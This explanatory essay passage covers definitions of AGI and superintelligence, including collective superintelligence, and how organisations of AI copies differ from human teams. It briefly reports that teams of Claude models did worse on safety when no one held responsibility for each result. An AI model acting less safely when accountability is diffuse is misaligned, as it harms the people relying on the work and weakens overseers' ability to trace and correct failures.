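Other definitions of AGI compare the system with different individuals. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests imagining the ten most competent people one knows of, combined into one tireless person. It reserves "superintelligence" for feats beyond any collection of humans.

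The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines collective superintelligence by what a system is made of as well as what it can do. The reference entry *Collective superintelligence* describes it as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Current systems include organisations, so an aircraft manufacturer does not qualify merely because it can design an airliner and no single person can. Bostrom also ties the threshold to performance at the time he was writing, so it does not rise as organisations improve. A single enormous model could be an ASI under Genewein and colleagues' definition, but it would not be a collective superintelligence because it is not made up of smaller intellects.

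Suppose an AI is slightly better than the best living expert at every cognitive task, but cannot match a large company at designing aircraft. It would reach the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, but it would not be a collective superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues would place it in the wide gap between AGI and ASI, though they accept that it would arguably be superintelligent in some sense. People may therefore agree about what the system can do and still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived.

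Nobody can run the comparison with 2010 technology, because experts cannot forget what they have learned since. A partial substitute is to look at how AI does on problems that experts have long studied. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), a problem that mathematicians had worked on for decades. AI found methods that an entire field had not, but ASI requires similar success in almost every field.

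*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a collective standard that would be easier to test. A superintelligent system has to beat teams of experts by a statistically clear margin on every family of tasks, with the same tests, equipment and limits on cost. Such limits matter a great deal when an AI system can have many copies. Genewein and colleagues cite, among other achievements, the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A single programmer would have had to convert more than 35,000 lines a day, which is far beyond one person. A company with 500 programmers might have managed it at about 70 lines each a day, if they could have divided the work without getting in one another's way.

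### How copies differ from colleagues

A human organisation must train each member separately. If a surgeon takes ten years to train, a thousand surgeons take 10,000 years of training, and all of them will eventually retire. A developer can train one model in a speciality, copy it a thousand times along with its memory, and stop the copies when there is no more work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which accounts for both hardware and software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. A system of 1,000 copies could therefore grow to 10,000 within a year, even if the model did not improve.

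Copies can also share what they learn much more directly than people can. When a nurse learns something from a difficult case, she has to explain it, and her colleagues may misunderstand or forget. AI copies can pass on complete records of their work, although Genewein and colleagues note that watching a record of someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them. Copies can also average the changes that each one's experience would make to the model and apply the result to all of them.

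Organisations of copies might therefore need fewer layers of management. A human chief executive cannot talk to 10,000 employees, so information passes up through managers, who leave things out. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to all of them. But hierarchies also make someone responsible for each result, and teams of Claude models did worse on safety when nobody had that responsibility.

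The main disadvantage of copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand may provide little more independent judgement than a few. They may also gain less from specialising. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, and groups are efficient mostly because their members work in parallel. Specialists in human organisations gain from working together partly because they know different things. Genewein and colleagues consider how far similar models can gain in the same way an open question.

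Making copies does not by itself create a group agent. If three identical copies see the same facts and their answers involve no randomness, they will vote the same way on every question. If each copy is consistent, the majority will be too, and the group will have no views that its members lack. Once the copies have worked on different cases, they may disagree as the three workers did. A group of copies with a shared plan and fixed procedures, such as a fully automated company, could then be an agent by List's criteria.

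A million copies of a model that answer unrelated questions from a million customers are more like the pedestrians. Treating them as one agent would not help anyone predict what they will do next. Unlike the pedestrians, though, they are all affected by any fault in the model, just as a manufacturer has to recall every car built with the same badly designed brakes.

Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* argues that all known minds are collective intelligences, because every mind consists of parts, and in living things those parts are themselves agents to some extent. This is a good reason not to treat individuals and groups as completely different kinds of thing, but the distinction is still useful. Employees have separate memories and can leave their organisation, whereas a person's brain cells share one body and one life and cannot move to another person.

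These features nearly always occur together in people, so people are easy to count. In AI systems, some can be present without the others. Two copies of a system begin with the same memories, become different as soon as they start separate jobs, and may later combine what they have learned. How many systems there are depends on the purpose of the count. A thousand copies that each read a different patient's records do the reading of a thousand doctors. But if they all read the same patient's records and recommend the same drug, the patient may have little more than one opinion.
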